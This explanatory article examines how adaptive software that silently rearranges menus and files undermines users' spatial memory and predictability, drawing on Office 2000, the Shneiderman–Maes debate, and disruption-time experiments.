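# The predictability costs of AI systems that silently reorganize a user's workspace

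## What it means for software to reorganize a workspace

Many programs record how people use them and rearrange what those people see in response. For example, a word processor may move frequently used commands to the front of a menu, or a mail program may move newsletters out of the inbox. Such changes can save time by making the things a person needs easier to reach. But they also move things from where the person has learned to find them, and anyone who doesn't know about the change may look in the wrong place or click on the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this tradeoff since the 1980s, long before present-day AI systems, and Microsoft tried this kind of rearrangement in its Office programs around the turn of the century.

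### The menus of Office 2000

By the late 1990s Office had so many commands that the trade press called it "bloated". Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)*, a later account from inside the Office team, explains that Microsoft responded by showing fewer commands at a time. In Office 2000 each menu opened in a short version, and the full list appeared when the user waited a few seconds or clicked an arrow at the bottom. The software added a command to the short menu when the user chose it from the full one, and removed commands that went unused. Microsoft's support article *How Outlook Promotes and Demotes Menus Based on Usage* gives the timing for Outlook, the Office mail program. Unused commands "aged", and some disappeared from the short menu after three sessions. A session was at least 12 hours of use and ended when the user quit the program.

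Each program stored its record of the user's habits in a small file in the user's settings folder. As Findlater and McGrenere note in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), people could neither view nor change that record. They could switch the feature off or reset it. According to Microsoft's *How to reset personal menus in Office XP and Office 2000 programs*, the reset deleted the whole record and restored the default set of visible commands, so people could not use it to restore the menu they had the week before.

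The design failed because commands did not stay in the same place. Microsoft did not dare change the order of well-known commands, so when the long menu opened, the extra items appeared between the ones already showing and shifted them on the screen. A user who had just searched the short menu had to start again from the top. Microsoft recalls that people found a command in one place and "two days later it wasn't there anymore". The company says most customers turned the feature off, but gives no figure. However, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence of strong reactions both for and against.

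Some Word 2000 users did not know that its menus were adapting to them. In a field study reported in *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software*, McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002) asked 20 people to explain how the expanding menus worked. The researchers had to tell seven of them that the short menus were based on their own usage. All 20 had used Word 2000 for at least a month, for at least three hours a week.

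### Terms

A *workspace* is the arrangement of controls (menus, toolbars and panels) and content (files, folders, mail and browser tabs) that a person works with. *Silent reorganization* is a change to that arrangement that the system makes without prompting the user first or clearly notifying them afterwards. Changes to the Office menus were silent in this sense for at least seven of McGrenere's twenty participants.

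Findlater and McGrenere sort changeable interfaces by who controls the change. The system controls it in an *adaptive* interface, the user controls it in an *adaptable* one, and the two share control in a *mixed-initiative* one, as when a program suggests moving a command to the top of a menu and waits for the user to agree. The earliest Windows versions of Word and Excel had short and full menus, according to Microsoft's *New Rectangles to the Rescue?*, but the user switched between them with a command. The menus of Office 2000 looked much the same but behaved quite differently, because the list now changed on its own.

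The *user model* is the record of the user's habits that the system keeps and uses to determine what to move. The *mental model* is what the user believes about where things are and how the system behaves. The two can diverge for weeks because every click can update the user model, while the mental model changes only when the user notices something or hears about it. *Predictability* is how easily a user can foresee what the system will change and where an item will be. Predictability falls when users cannot see the user model, because they then have to guess the system's rule from its effects.

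It also matters whether the system moves controls or content. Controls, such as menu commands and buttons, come in a fixed set that the maker designed, so a reset button can restore the factory arrangement. Content has no such default, because only the user or the user's colleagues decided that, for example, the contract belongs in the folder "March". Other things may depend on its being there, such as a link in an email or a co-worker's habit of looking in that folder. Software can also generate a new interface for each request, with buttons and panels to suit it. Nothing has moved in that case, because there was no settled position to begin with, but the user loses the chance to get faster by practice unless the generated screens resemble one another.

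### Time, errors and safety

The most obvious effect of moving an item is that it takes longer to find. A move can also cause a *wrong-target error*, in which a person acts on an item other than the one they intended, for example because another item now sits in its place. Many of these errors are trivial, and an undo command fixes them within a second or two. The *safety cost* of a reorganization is the expected harm from the errors, missed information and lost work it causes, not counting lost time. This harm can occur even when the user makes no mistake. For example, if a mail program files a warning in a folder the recipient never opens, the recipient will miss it.

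An invented example shows why an average can hide this. A clerk in a clinic makes 10,000 menu selections over some months. The program moves likely commands to the top, which saves half a second on 95 percent of selections and costs three extra seconds on the rest:

9,500 × 0.5 s − 500 × 3 s = 3,250 s

The clerk has saved about 54 minutes over 10,000 selections, roughly a third of a second each. But on one of those selections, "Send to all" had moved to where "Save draft" used to be, and the clerk sent a patient's test results to a mailing list. If correcting the mistake takes an eight-hour working day, it takes almost nine times as long as the feature saved, yet the feature would still look like a success in a study that measured only speed.

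More generally, let *g* be the average time saved per selection and *p* the increase in the probability of a serious error compared with a menu that stays put. The feature breaks even when the harm of one such error, measured in time, equals *g*/*p*. With the clerk's figures, that is 0.325 s divided by 1/10,000, the same 54 minutes. If the harm is greater, the average time saved does not make up for it. Converting harm into minutes also makes little sense for some harms, and here the leak harmed the patient rather than the clerk who saved the time.

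### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether software should act on a user's behalf at all, first at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January and then at the CHI conference in Atlanta in March. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term *direct manipulation* in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse what they did. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built *software agents*, by which she meant programs that learn a person's habits and interests, take initiative, and keep running while the person does other things. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which contains excerpts from the debates, is still the usual starting point for this question.

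Shneiderman argued that people will take responsibility for what they do with a computer only if they understand the display and can predict what their actions will produce. Part of the case concerned satisfaction. ACM (1997), the computing society behind the Atlanta conference, stated in a press release before the event that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman's answer to an audience question about cockpits and medical systems is more relevant here: in an emergency, people cannot solve problems and "can only do what's rehearsed and predictable". Operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped them. If Shneiderman is right about emergencies, a familiar layout that is slightly worse on an ordinary day may still be better when something goes wrong, because rehearsal helps little if the controls have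 moved since.

Shneiderman welcomed adaptation "below the table" as long as it did not interfere with the user's ability to predict what would happen. For example, when someone saves a file, the operating system manages disk space and compression out of sight, and the file is still there under its name. Silent reorganization is not below the table, because it changes which folder holds a document rather than which disk sectors do.

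Maes argued that people have to delegate once they have too much to manage, as they already do to assistants and car mechanics. Twenty years earlier, Maes said, every file was where the user had put it, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. On the Web, pages moved or disappeared overnight regardless of what the interface designer did. Most new users also had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. "We cannot just add more and more sliders and buttons," Maes said. Maes thought users could give up control over details if the job came out more or less right, but should never feel out of control.

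The history of Office supports Maes's point about clutter. An internal Microsoft design memo said that "we just add and add" and that the programs had become too complicated for anyone to form a coherent mental model of them. This is a problem for defenders of fixed layouts, because a menu can stay in the same place for years without anyone learning it.

An alternative is to let people reorganize their workspaces themselves, but the evidence on whether they will is mixed. Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, interviewed 51 MIT staff members who worked on highly adjustable Unix systems. Many did not use the customization features at all, and 63 percent named lack of time as a barrier. *Let's Talk About Customization* (2006) reports Microsoft usage data showing that Office 2003 ran with customized menus or toolbars in fewer than 2 percent of sessions. On workplace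 visits, Microsoft's researchers saw that some of the rearranging was accidental, and people often asked them how to get the menus back to the top of the window. McGrenere and colleagues, who favoured user control, call users' reluctance to customize a primary argument for adaptive interfaces. Gajos and colleagues add that people who do customize often fail to do so again when their work changes.

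By contrast, *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) found that 92 percent of 101 WordPerfect users had customized something. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this study counted people where Microsoft counted sessions, and it included settings such as the interval between automatic backups. Still, 77 percent had altered the button bar, which was easy to change, so it is too strong to say that people don't customize. Only 4 percent had altered the menus, and ease of use probably explains part of the difference.

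Mackay also found that two triggers for customizing tied as the most common among participants, at 43 percent each: noticing that they kept repeating the same actions, and a change in the system that they wanted to reverse. Everyone who customized had made some changes to keep their old patterns of use. This weakens the case for adaptive interfaces, because many of the people who customized were trying to keep the software from changing. The low rate of customization therefore does not show that people would welcome a program that does the rearranging for them.

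Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Most of the agents Maes described recommended web pages, films or people and did not move the user's own things, so a defence of them does not necessarily justify software that moves files. Maes had also picked applications in which mistakes do little harm, because it would be "very hard to make agents that always come up with the right answer". That choice does not answer Shneiderman's point about emergencies. Two years after the debate, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, using a scheduling assistant called Lookout as the example.

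*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) calls the 1997 debate canonical and describes current AI agents as a return of the same dream. Both debaters are still taking part. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, regards AI as a tool or "supertool", and would let it set defaults and make recommendations inside visible control panels whose actions are easy to reverse. Maes remains optimistic about agents but told the journalist Reece Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that engineers have built the present ones with too little thought for their users and that the systems are "not at all optimized for human-design issues".

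## How people learn where things are, and what a move costs them

Someone who opens an unfamiliar program has to read its menus to find a command. After enough practice, they remember where it is and go straight to it. *Spatial memory*, the ability to remember locations, includes both finding one's way through a place and remembering where objects are. Scarr, Cockburn and Gutwin (2012) note in *Supporting and Exploiting Spatial Memory in User Interfaces* that people who are good at one are not always good at the other. Finding a command in a menu, a file on a desktop or an app on a phone depends mainly on the second ability.

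### From searching to remembering

People who don't know where an item is have to look through the menu, so their search time grows in proportion to the number of items. For people who do know, the time needed to recall the location grows only with the logarithm of that number. If a menu grows from 20 items to 40, search time roughly doubles, but the base-2 logarithm rises by less than a quarter, from 4.3 to 5.3. Knowing where things are therefore helps most in large programs, which designers are also most tempted to rearrange.

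With enough practice, people can also operate the controls without thinking about them, which psychologists call *automaticity*, and concentrate on their work instead. But someone who no longer reads a label before clicking is less likely to notice when the software has silently put a different one in its place.

People can learn where items are only if the layout has enough *spatial stability*, the degree to which items keep their positions over time, either on the screen or relative to one another. *Understanding and Exploiting Spatial Memory in the Design of Efficient Command Selection* (Scarr, 2014) describes CommandMaps, an interface that uses this stability by showing all of a program's commands at once in a fixed grid. A user who knows where a command is can reach it without opening a menu first. When Scarr and co-workers compared CommandMaps with menus and with Microsoft's Ribbon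 toolbar, they found no significant difference for new users, but experienced users were significantly faster with CommandMaps. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stability, because ordinary menus also stay in place, but it does show that people can make good use of what they know about locations when the interface allows it.

Gutwin, Van Der Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Limits of the Spatial Approach*, compared a stable layout with a changing one. Twenty people searched catalogues of 700 products, such as graphics cards. In the stable version, all 700 pictures stayed on one large screen, and filtering by price or manufacturer highlighted the matches and dimmed the rest. In the changing version, each filter produced a new set of pages with 24 products on each. Participants looked for the same six products in each of eight rounds, with less information about them in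 the later rounds.

The stable version was slower when people looked for a product for the first time and significantly faster when they returned to it, and the total times were similar. Participants also used fewer and fewer filters in the stable version but relied on them throughout in the paged one. They said the stable version was faster and made it easier to remember where things were, but 13 of the 20 preferred the paged version. Picture size may partly explain this preference, because the stable version had to fit everything on one screen and its pictures measured 19 by 12 millimetres, compared with 106 by 82 in the paged version.

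Stability therefore helps when people return to the same items. *Effectiveness of Spatial Overviews for Navigating Software Projects* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that people navigate faster with a stable overview than by scrolling, filtering or opening nested folders, particularly when they often go back to the same things. A folder that someone opens every morning needs a stable position, though a search result they will open once can appear anywhere.

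Software can also help people find things without moving anything, for example by highlighting the commands they are most likely to need, but this too can interfere with learning. Scarr, Gutwin and colleagues (2015), in *StencilMaps and EphemeralMaps*, found that highlighting helps people identify a command quickly, especially in an unfamiliar layout. People may do better in the long run without highlighting, because the harder search makes them form and use spatial memories. People who are used to accurate highlighting may therefore be less able to find a command when the program highlights the wrong one.

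The shape of a layout also affects how well people remember where things are. Most toolbars and folders arrange icons in rows and columns. *Aligning interface objects hinders location recall and may induce collinear errors* (2023) reports from four experiments that alignment made locations harder to recall and may lead people to choose a different item along the same line. If so, people who misremember a position in a grid are likely to click another icon in the same row or column rather than the empty space between icons.

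### A formula for the change from novice to expert

In 2007 Andy Cockburn, Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg combined search and recall in a model of how long people take to choose from a menu. Hui, Partridge and Boutilier (2009), in *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption*, restate it as follows:

*T* = *T*d + *T*p

*T*d = (1 − *e*) *T*vs + *e* *T*hh

The terms are:

- *T* is the total time to select an item.
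- *T*p is the pointing time, or how long it takes to move the cursor to the item. It follows Fitts's law, *a* log₂(*d*/*w* + 1) + *b*, where *d* is the distance to the item, *w* is the item's size, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers measure for a given device.
- *T*d is the decision time, or how long the user takes to work out where to point.
- *T*vs is the decision time of a complete novice, who has to search by eye. It grows linearly with the number of items.
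- *T*hh is the decision time of a complete expert. It follows the Hick–Hyman law, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of items if all are equally likely, and it is shorter for items the user chooses often.
- *e* is the user's expertise with that item's location, from 0 for a novice to 1 for an expert.

Suppose that search takes 0.1 seconds per item and recall takes 0.1 seconds for each doubling in the number of items. In a menu of 20 equally popular items, a novice needs 2 seconds to decide and an expert needs 0.43. Someone halfway between them, with *e* = 0.5, needs about 1.2 seconds. Expertise applies to each item separately, so the same person can be an expert on "Save" and a novice on "Mail merge".

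Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg found that the model's predictions very closely matched measured times for four menu designs, including some that rearranged themselves. In *Why It's Quick to be Square*, Ahlström, Cockburn and colleagues (2010) used a later model to predict correctly that menus laid out in a square would overtake traditional and pie-shaped ones as users gained experience. An experiment that ends before that happens can therefore favour the wrong design.

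In this model, moving an item lowers *e*, so an expert on that item becomes more like a novice. How far *e* falls depends on whether the whole layout moves or only part of it.

### Moving everything together

People cope well when a layout moves as a unit. Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the robustness and performance of spatially consistent interfaces*, had people use a spatial interface after it was shifted, resized, rotated or shown in perspective. Only large rotations strongly affected performance. The items kept their places relative to one another, and people seem to remember those relative positions. For example, someone who knows that a button is in the top right corner of a window can still find it after dragging the window across the screen.

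An earlier experiment suggests how large a change people can tolerate. *Effects of 2D geometric transformations on visual memory* (2006) reports a "no-cost zone" for each type of change, within which speed and accuracy did not suffer. The zone extended to 45 degrees for rotation and to at least a 20 percent reduction for shrinking the display. The experiment tested visual memory, not command selection, so these limits may not apply exactly to menus and toolbars.

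The 2013 study also compared scaling with *reflowing*, which is what many programs do when a window changes size. A reflowing program keeps the icons the same size and wraps them onto new rows. If twelve icons are arranged in rows of four and the window narrows to three columns, only the first three icons keep their row and column. The fourth, for example, moves from the end of the first row to the start of the second. A scaling program shrinks all the icons and leaves them in rows of four. Scarr and colleagues found that scaling "dramatically outperforms" reflowing. Scarr reports that in a file browser, scaling also beat scrolling when people returned to items after the window had changed size.

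Most silent reorganization is more like reflowing than scaling. Suppose a program *promotes* a command, meaning that it moves or copies the command to a place that is easier to reach. If it moves the command to the top of a menu, the displaced commands keep their order but shift down one place, and the promoted command loses all its old neighbours. A program that sorts a whole folder by predicted relevance can change every item's neighbours at once, and then little of what the user has learned still applies.

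### How certain a user is of a location

When an item moves, people who knew its old place are worse off than novices in one respect, because they lose time looking there first. Hui and colleagues built their model to estimate this extra time, so that adaptive software could weigh it before moving anything. They represent the user's mental model of each item as the probability that the user will look for it first in each place in the menu. For someone who has never opened the menu, all the places might be equally likely. With practice, one place becomes much more likely than the others.

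*Mental model strength*, *M*, reduces these probabilities to a number from 0 to 1 for how certain the user is:

*M* = 1 − *H*/*H*max

Here *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. *H* is zero when the user is sure of one place and reaches its maximum, *H*max, when all places are equally likely. In a menu with 20 places, *H*max is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. For a user who hesitates between two equally likely places, *H* is 1 bit, so *M* = 1 − 1/4.32 = 0.77. With four equally likely places *M* is 0.54, and with all 20 it is 0.

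Strength measures how certain a user is of an item's location, whether or not the user is right. After a silent move, strength can be close to 1 for the item's old location.

Each time the user selects an item, its strength moves toward a value *C*:

*M*new = (1 − *λ*) *M*old + *λC*

*C* is higher for items the user has selected often. It is also higher if the user has often selected neighbouring items, because people see an item's neighbours on the way to it. The learning rate *λ* determines how far *M* moves at each selection. Hui and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their simulations, so each selection closes half the gap.

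When the user selects something else, the item's strength shrinks by a constant factor:

*M*new = *βM*old

With the value they chose, *β* = 0.9, strength halves after about seven selections of other items. They assumed this very fast rate of forgetting rather than measuring it, and other evidence suggests that people remember locations for much longer. Gutwin and colleagues cite studies of Data Mountain, a design in which people arranged web bookmarks on a sloping surface. In those studies, the spatial layout still helped people retrieve pages faster after a three-month gap.

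The difference matters most for commands that people rarely use but know well. If people forget more slowly than the model predicts, software that relies on it will underestimate how sure people are of where those commands are, and will move the commands too readily. The controls that people rehearse for emergencies, which concerned Shneiderman in the debate with Maes, are often of this kind.

In the model, a user's beliefs after a move are a mixture of the old ones and those a newcomer to the changed menu would form. A second learning rate, *α*, determines how quickly the new beliefs replace the old. Hui and colleagues also set it to 0.5, so the old location loses half of its remaining influence at each step. They compare the effect to muscle memory because people may keep going to the old place even after they learn that the item has moved.

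### What a move cost 48 people

Hui and colleagues then ran two experiments to get numbers for the model. They kept the data from 48 participants and excluded five others whose times had not generally improved with practice, assuming that these five had not been paying attention. Participants first made 29 selections from a menu of 20 or 40 items with names such as "Flounder". Only four items were targets, and participants selected one of them once and the others 4, 8 and 16 times.

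The researchers then replaced every label with meaningless consonants, so that "Flounder" might become "Xtnxctzr", and asked participants to point three times to where each original item had been, including some of the targets' neighbours. They calculated strength from how widely the three answers varied, so someone who pointed to the same wrong place three times would have scored high.

Strength was moderately correlated with how confident participants said they were (*r* = 0.46), but it was not correlated with how quickly they answered. It increased with use of the item and with use of its neighbours. Menu length had at most a marginal effect, and a separator line near the item made no clear difference. For an item whose neighbours the user never selects, the researchers fitted the formula

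*C* = 0.11 log(0.44*f* + 1) + 0.50

where *f* is the number of times the user has selected the item. With natural logarithms, *C* is 0.54 after one selection and 0.73 after sixteen. Where participants had often used a neighbouring item, the corresponding values are about 0.61 and 0.80. The first few selections therefore teach people more than later ones do.

In the second experiment the same people practised new items 1, 4 or 16 times. The system then moved an item, or left it where it was, and participants had to select it once more. The system made three kinds of moves. It swapped an item with the one above it, moved it to the top of the menu, or hid it in a section at the bottom that stayed closed until the user opened it. *Disruption time*, *D*, is the extra time a user needs to find an item because it has moved. Hui and colleagues fitted these lines, with *D* in milliseconds:

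- Swap: *D* = 1423*M* + 158
- Move to top: *D* = 2865*M*
- Hide: *D* = 6033*M* + 2901

They had sorted the strengths into three groups of equal size, with means of 0.26, 0.66 and 0.90. For those means, the lines give the following disruption times:

| Mental model strength | Swap with item above | Move to top | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (weak) | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 4.5 s |
| 0.66 (medium) | 1.1 s | 1.9 s | 6.9 s |
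| 0.90 (strong) | 1.4 s | 2.6 s | 8.3 s |

The people who knew an item's location best lost the most time when it moved. Moving an item to the top of a menu delayed the group that knew its location well about three and a half times as much as the group that knew it less well, even though the top is the easiest place to reach. Swapping an item with its neighbor caused less delay, probably because people looking at the old place could see the item right next to it.

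Hiding an item slowed people far more than any other change. On the fitted line, the delay is 2.9 seconds even for someone with no idea where the item was, though part of that is presumably the time needed to open the closed section. The short menus in Office 2000 hid unused commands, and users probably had weak mental models of many of them, but even the group with weak mental models in this experiment lost 4.5 seconds.

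The move also leaves users less certain. Hui and colleagues multiply strength by a factor *δ* = exp(−(*D*/3.977)²), with *D* in seconds. A swap reduces an item's strength from 0.9 to 0.79, a move to the top reduces it to 0.59, and hiding the item reduces it to about 0.01. In the last case, the user has to learn the location almost from the beginning. The researchers chose the shape of this curve themselves, guided by participants' ratings. Moves that participants rated as slightly disruptive had slowed them by about 1.5 seconds on average, and those rated as highly disruptive had slowed them by about 6.

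These figures are rough. The researchers describe the data as noisy, so they sorted it into groups. The lines explain 50 percent of the variance for swapping, 80 percent for moving to the top and 90 percent for hiding, but a line fits three groups more easily than individual measurements. The strengths also came from the first experiment, not from the items that moved in the second.

The experiment probably underestimates how much a silent move disrupts people at work. After each of these tests, the researchers asked participants whether the item had moved, so participants soon knew that items could move. The item also always stayed in the same menu of 20 or 40 entries. When an AI system moves a file to another folder, the user may have thousands of places to search, and may first wonder whether they deleted it.

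### When a move pays for itself

A move to the top saves a little pointing time at every later use, while the disruption fades as the user learns the new location. Hui and colleagues add up both over the uses still to come. Their full formula covers every item in the menu and weights each by how likely the user is to select it. For a single item, with equal weight on savings and disruption, the move pays if

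*S* × (*γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*ᴴ) > *D* × (*g* + *g*² + … + *g*ᴴ), where *g* = (1 − *α*)*γ*

*S* is the time saved per use and *D* is the initial disruption time. The exponent H is the number of future uses, not the entropy above. The discount factor *γ* makes later uses count for less. The disruption also shrinks by a factor of 1 − *α* at each use as the user learns.

In their simulations and their usability test, Hui and colleagues used 50 uses, *γ* = 0.95 and *α* = 0.5. The sum on the left is then 17.54 and the one on the right is 0.905. For an item with a strength of 0.9, moving it to the top costs 2.58 seconds at first, so the break-even point is

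*S* = 2.58 × 0.905 / 17.54 = 0.13 seconds per use

Fitts's law gives a rough estimate of when a move saves that much. If the constant *a* has an illustrative value of 0.1 seconds, moving an item from third place to first saves 0.10 seconds per use, which is too little. Moving it from tenth place to first saves 0.25 seconds, nearly twice the amount needed.

But a move from tenth place to first also pushes nine other items down one place each. Suppose the user knows these equally well, selects all nine equally often, and selects the nine together as often as the promoted item. If a shift of one place slows the user as much as a swap, the break-even point rises from 0.13 to 0.21 seconds. The nine items are also slightly further away, which adds almost 0.03 seconds. The promotion then saves the user about a hundredth of a second per use. This result depends on the invented constant, but it shows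 how much of the benefit can be lost by displacing other items.

The break-even point is also sensitive to the settings. The formula applies the learning factor from the first use after the move, so it counts less than half of the measured disruption for that use. If the first use counted in full, the item would have to save 0.27 seconds instead of 0.13. With ten future uses instead of 50, it would have to save 0.31 seconds. The number of future uses matters a great deal in practice because Hui and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the system makes no further changes after the move. A program that rearranges a menu every few days may never leave an item in place for the 50 uses that would justify moving it.

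Users also differ in how much disruption they will accept, so the model lets them weight savings and disruption differently. If disruption counts nine times as much as savings, the move has to save 1.2 seconds per use, which is more than better pointing can normally achieve, but 0.015 seconds is enough if savings count nine times as much as disruption.

Hui and colleagues tested the model on simulated users, who made 50 selections from a menu of 20 items. A few items accounted for most of the selections, as is typical of real menus. A system that considered only expected savings in 36 percent of cases moved items whose location the user already knew well, and it caused an average of 130 milliseconds of disruption per selection. A system that gave equal weight to savings and disruption reduced these figures to 0.18 percent and 6 milliseconds. It was also slightly faster, at 1,284 milliseconds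 per selection compared with 1,301.

The fastest menu in that simulation never changed. It listed the items by how often the user would select them, and selections took 1,197 milliseconds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers gave this menu the true frequencies in advance, and no real program has them. Rearranging a menu also can't help much if the user has no favourites. When the simulated users selected all items equally often, the average times for all seven menus were between 1,700 and 1,703 milliseconds.

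Eight people then used four of the menus. With a few favourite items, they took 1,513 milliseconds per selection with the fixed menu, 1,817 with the one that accounted for disruption, and 2,966 with one that moved four items at random after each selection. A split menu, which keeps the items it predicts the user will need in a section at the top, took 1,760. The menu that accounted for disruption was about as fast as the split menu and moved well-known items less often, 5.2 percent compared with 9.8. Participants also rated it less frustrating and easier to use on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

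Each participant's weights depended on whether they said they would use adaptive menus that sped up their work. Three said yes, four said maybe and one said no, so the results for users who want stability come from one person. With only eight participants, the test can show only that the method works in a real menu.

It also suggests that the simulation left out a large part of the delay. In the simulation, random rearrangement added about 0.3 seconds per selection compared with the fixed menu, counting both selection and disruption time. Real people lost almost 1.5 seconds. Hui and colleagues suspect that annoyance slowed participants down. People may also stop relying on memory once they have seen that items move. Gutwin and colleagues point out that rearranging a menu makes people double-check items before selecting them. If so, a move also slows people down on items that haven't moved,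 and the model includes no disruption time for those.

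## Experiments on menus and toolbars that rearrange themselves

Researchers have timed people using self-rearranging menus since the 1980s, and their results appear to conflict. These menus were faster than fixed ones in some experiments and slower in others. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of fixed menu, because the better its items are ordered, the harder it is to beat.

### A telephone directory that adapted to its user

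*Personalizable Directories* (Witten, Greenberg and Cleary, 1983) describes an electronic telephone directory that adapted to its user. To find a name, the user chose from a series of menus, each dividing the remaining names into alphabetical ranges. With 250,000 names and 16 ranges per menu, this took four or five choices.

The directory kept a probability for every name and raised it whenever the user looked that name up. It divided the names into ranges with about equal total probability rather than equal numbers of names. Names the user often looked up therefore ended up in very small ranges, or by themselves on the first menu. In the researchers' worked example, someone with 100 regular contacts needs just over two choices to reach any of them, and only about 1 percent more choices than before to reach anyone else.

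The ranges changed after each look-up, so the route to a name could change too. Witten and colleagues worried that this would confuse people by upsetting their predictions. They thought people would manage if the changes were consistent enough to anticipate, or at least to understand afterwards.

*Adaptive Personalized Interfaces* (Greenberg and Witten, 1985) reports a pilot experiment in which people were faster with the directory than with a version that did not adapt. Greenberg and Witten concluded that an interface can adapt successfully to its users, but they called their example highly constrained and warned that the result might not apply to other interfaces. The directory had two advantages that most menus lack. Gajos and colleagues point out that it had over a thousand entries, too many for people to develop strong habits about where each one was. The names also stayed in alphabetical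 order, so people could tell which range to choose even in a menu they had never seen.

### Reordering a whole menu

Rearranging a short menu may stop helping once people have learned where everything is. *A comparison of rule-based and positionally constant arrangements of computer menu items* (Somberg, 1987) compared menus with fixed positions to menus in alphabetical, popularity and random order. In the last three, items changed position between selections, according to a summary in *Split Menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994). People were fastest at first with alphabetical or popularity order, but after practice they were fastest with fixed positions. Random order was slowest throughout.

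Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, gave 63 people 24 tasks, half with a fixed menu and half with one that always kept the most frequently selected items at the top. In the first 12 tasks, people with the changing menu were significantly slower and, according to Sears and Shneiderman, made more errors. In the last 12, the type of menu didn't affect performance. Still, 81 percent of participants preferred the fixed menu, and Gajos and colleagues note that people said the changing one disoriented them.

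The fixed menu was alphabetical, so the system removed a useful order when it rearranged the items. Some of the delay may have come from losing that order rather than from the items moving.

### Changing a menu once

A split menu puts the popular items at the top and the rest below, with each group in the menu's usual order, such as alphabetical. Sears and Shneiderman tried this on the font menus of MacWrite and Microsoft Word at the University of Maryland and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Their software recorded people's selections for four weeks, rearranged each menu once, and then recorded for another five weeks. It moved the popular fonts to the top instead of copying them, so they no longer appeared in their old places.

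At Maryland, six people shared four computers with 28 fonts each. With split menus, their average selection time fell from 3.0 to 2.2 seconds in Word (27 percent) and from 3.6 to 1.5 seconds in MacWrite (58 percent). At NASA, eleven people had their own computers and an average of 11 fonts, and their time fell from 2.9 to 2.4 seconds (17 percent). Of the 13 people who answered a preference question, nine chose the split menus, one chose the alphabetical ones and three had no preference.

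These figures probably leave out most of the disruption the rearrangement caused. The researchers excluded the first fifth of the selections after the rearrangement as practice, but people would still have been looking in the old places then. Everyone also used the split menu second, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Some participants had used the alphabetical menus for years, but the researchers recorded only about 30 font selections per person, so many of them may not have known the menus by heart.

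In a laboratory experiment, 36 people then made 100 selections from each of nine 15-item menus. The menus were in alphabetical, split or popularity order and never changed during use. Three popular items accounted for 60 percent of the selections. The benefit of the split menu depended on where those items came in the alphabet, as the average times for the last 25 selections show:

| Popular items in the alphabetical menu | Alphabetical | Split | Popularity order |
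|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 1.67 s | 1.43 s | 1.52 s |
| In the middle | 1.66 s | 1.52 s | 1.55 s |
| Near the top | 1.38 s | 1.39 s | 1.55 s |

The split menu was significantly faster than the alphabetical one only when the popular items had been near the bottom. When they were already near the top, listing everything by popularity made people significantly slower. Participants also ranked popularity order last on average, because the items seemed to be in random order. People therefore do worse without a familiar order even when nothing moves afterwards, which supports the suspicion that losing it was part of the problem in Mitchell and Shneiderman's experiment.

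Sears and Shneiderman also derived a formula for the expected benefit of splitting a menu. Each time the user selects a popular item, moving it from position *a* to position *b* saves about 0.20 × log₂(*a*/*b*) seconds. Each place that a less popular item moves down costs about 0.06 seconds when the user selects it. In one of the test menus, the popular items were in positions 11, 13 and 15 and accounted for 24, 20 and 16 percent of selections. The split menu put them in positions 1, 2 and 3, and the other items moved down by 1.5 places per selection on average, counting selections of the popular items as zero. The average saving is therefore

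0.20 × (0.24 log₂ 11 + 0.20 log₂ 6.5 + 0.16 log₂ 5) − 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.26 seconds

By the end, the measured difference was 0.24 seconds. The formula does not include the time people lose by looking for an item in its old place. This omission matters little if a menu changes once, because people soon learn the new positions, but in a menu that keeps adapting, they may lose this time again after every change.

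### Who should choose the top items?

In a 2004 experiment by Findlater and McGrenere, 27 undergraduates used three kinds of split menu, each with room for four items in the top section. These items never changed in the static menus. Participants chose them in the adaptable menus, and the system chose them and kept changing them in the adaptive menus.

The researchers took the selections from 20 weeks of records of an office assistant using Word 2000. They used the File, Format and Insert menus but replaced the commands with unrelated words so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about Word. For example, "New" in the File menu might become "Paris" in a menu of cities. With each kind of menu, participants made 200 selections, took a short break and then repeated the same 200. They could set up the adaptable menus only during the break, so in the first round these were ordinary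 menus with an empty top section.

The adaptive menus reserved two of the top places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. Selecting one of these four items changed nothing. If a participant selected any other item, the system moved it to the top and sent back one of the four, so a single use of a rare command moved two items. To choose which item to send back, the system compared the least recently used of the "recent" items with the least used of the "frequent" ones and picked whichever the participant had selected less often.

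The average times for 200 selections were:

| Menu | First round, all 27 people | Second round, all 27 people | Second round, the 22 who customized properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 s | 307 s | 302 s |
| Adaptable | 411 s | 319 s | 301 s |
| Adaptive | 354 s | 332 s | 327 s |

In the second round, people took 25 seconds (8 percent) longer with the adaptive menus than with the static ones, or about an eighth of a second per selection. The static menus were significantly faster regardless of the order in which participants used the menus, and error rates were similar for all three types of menu.

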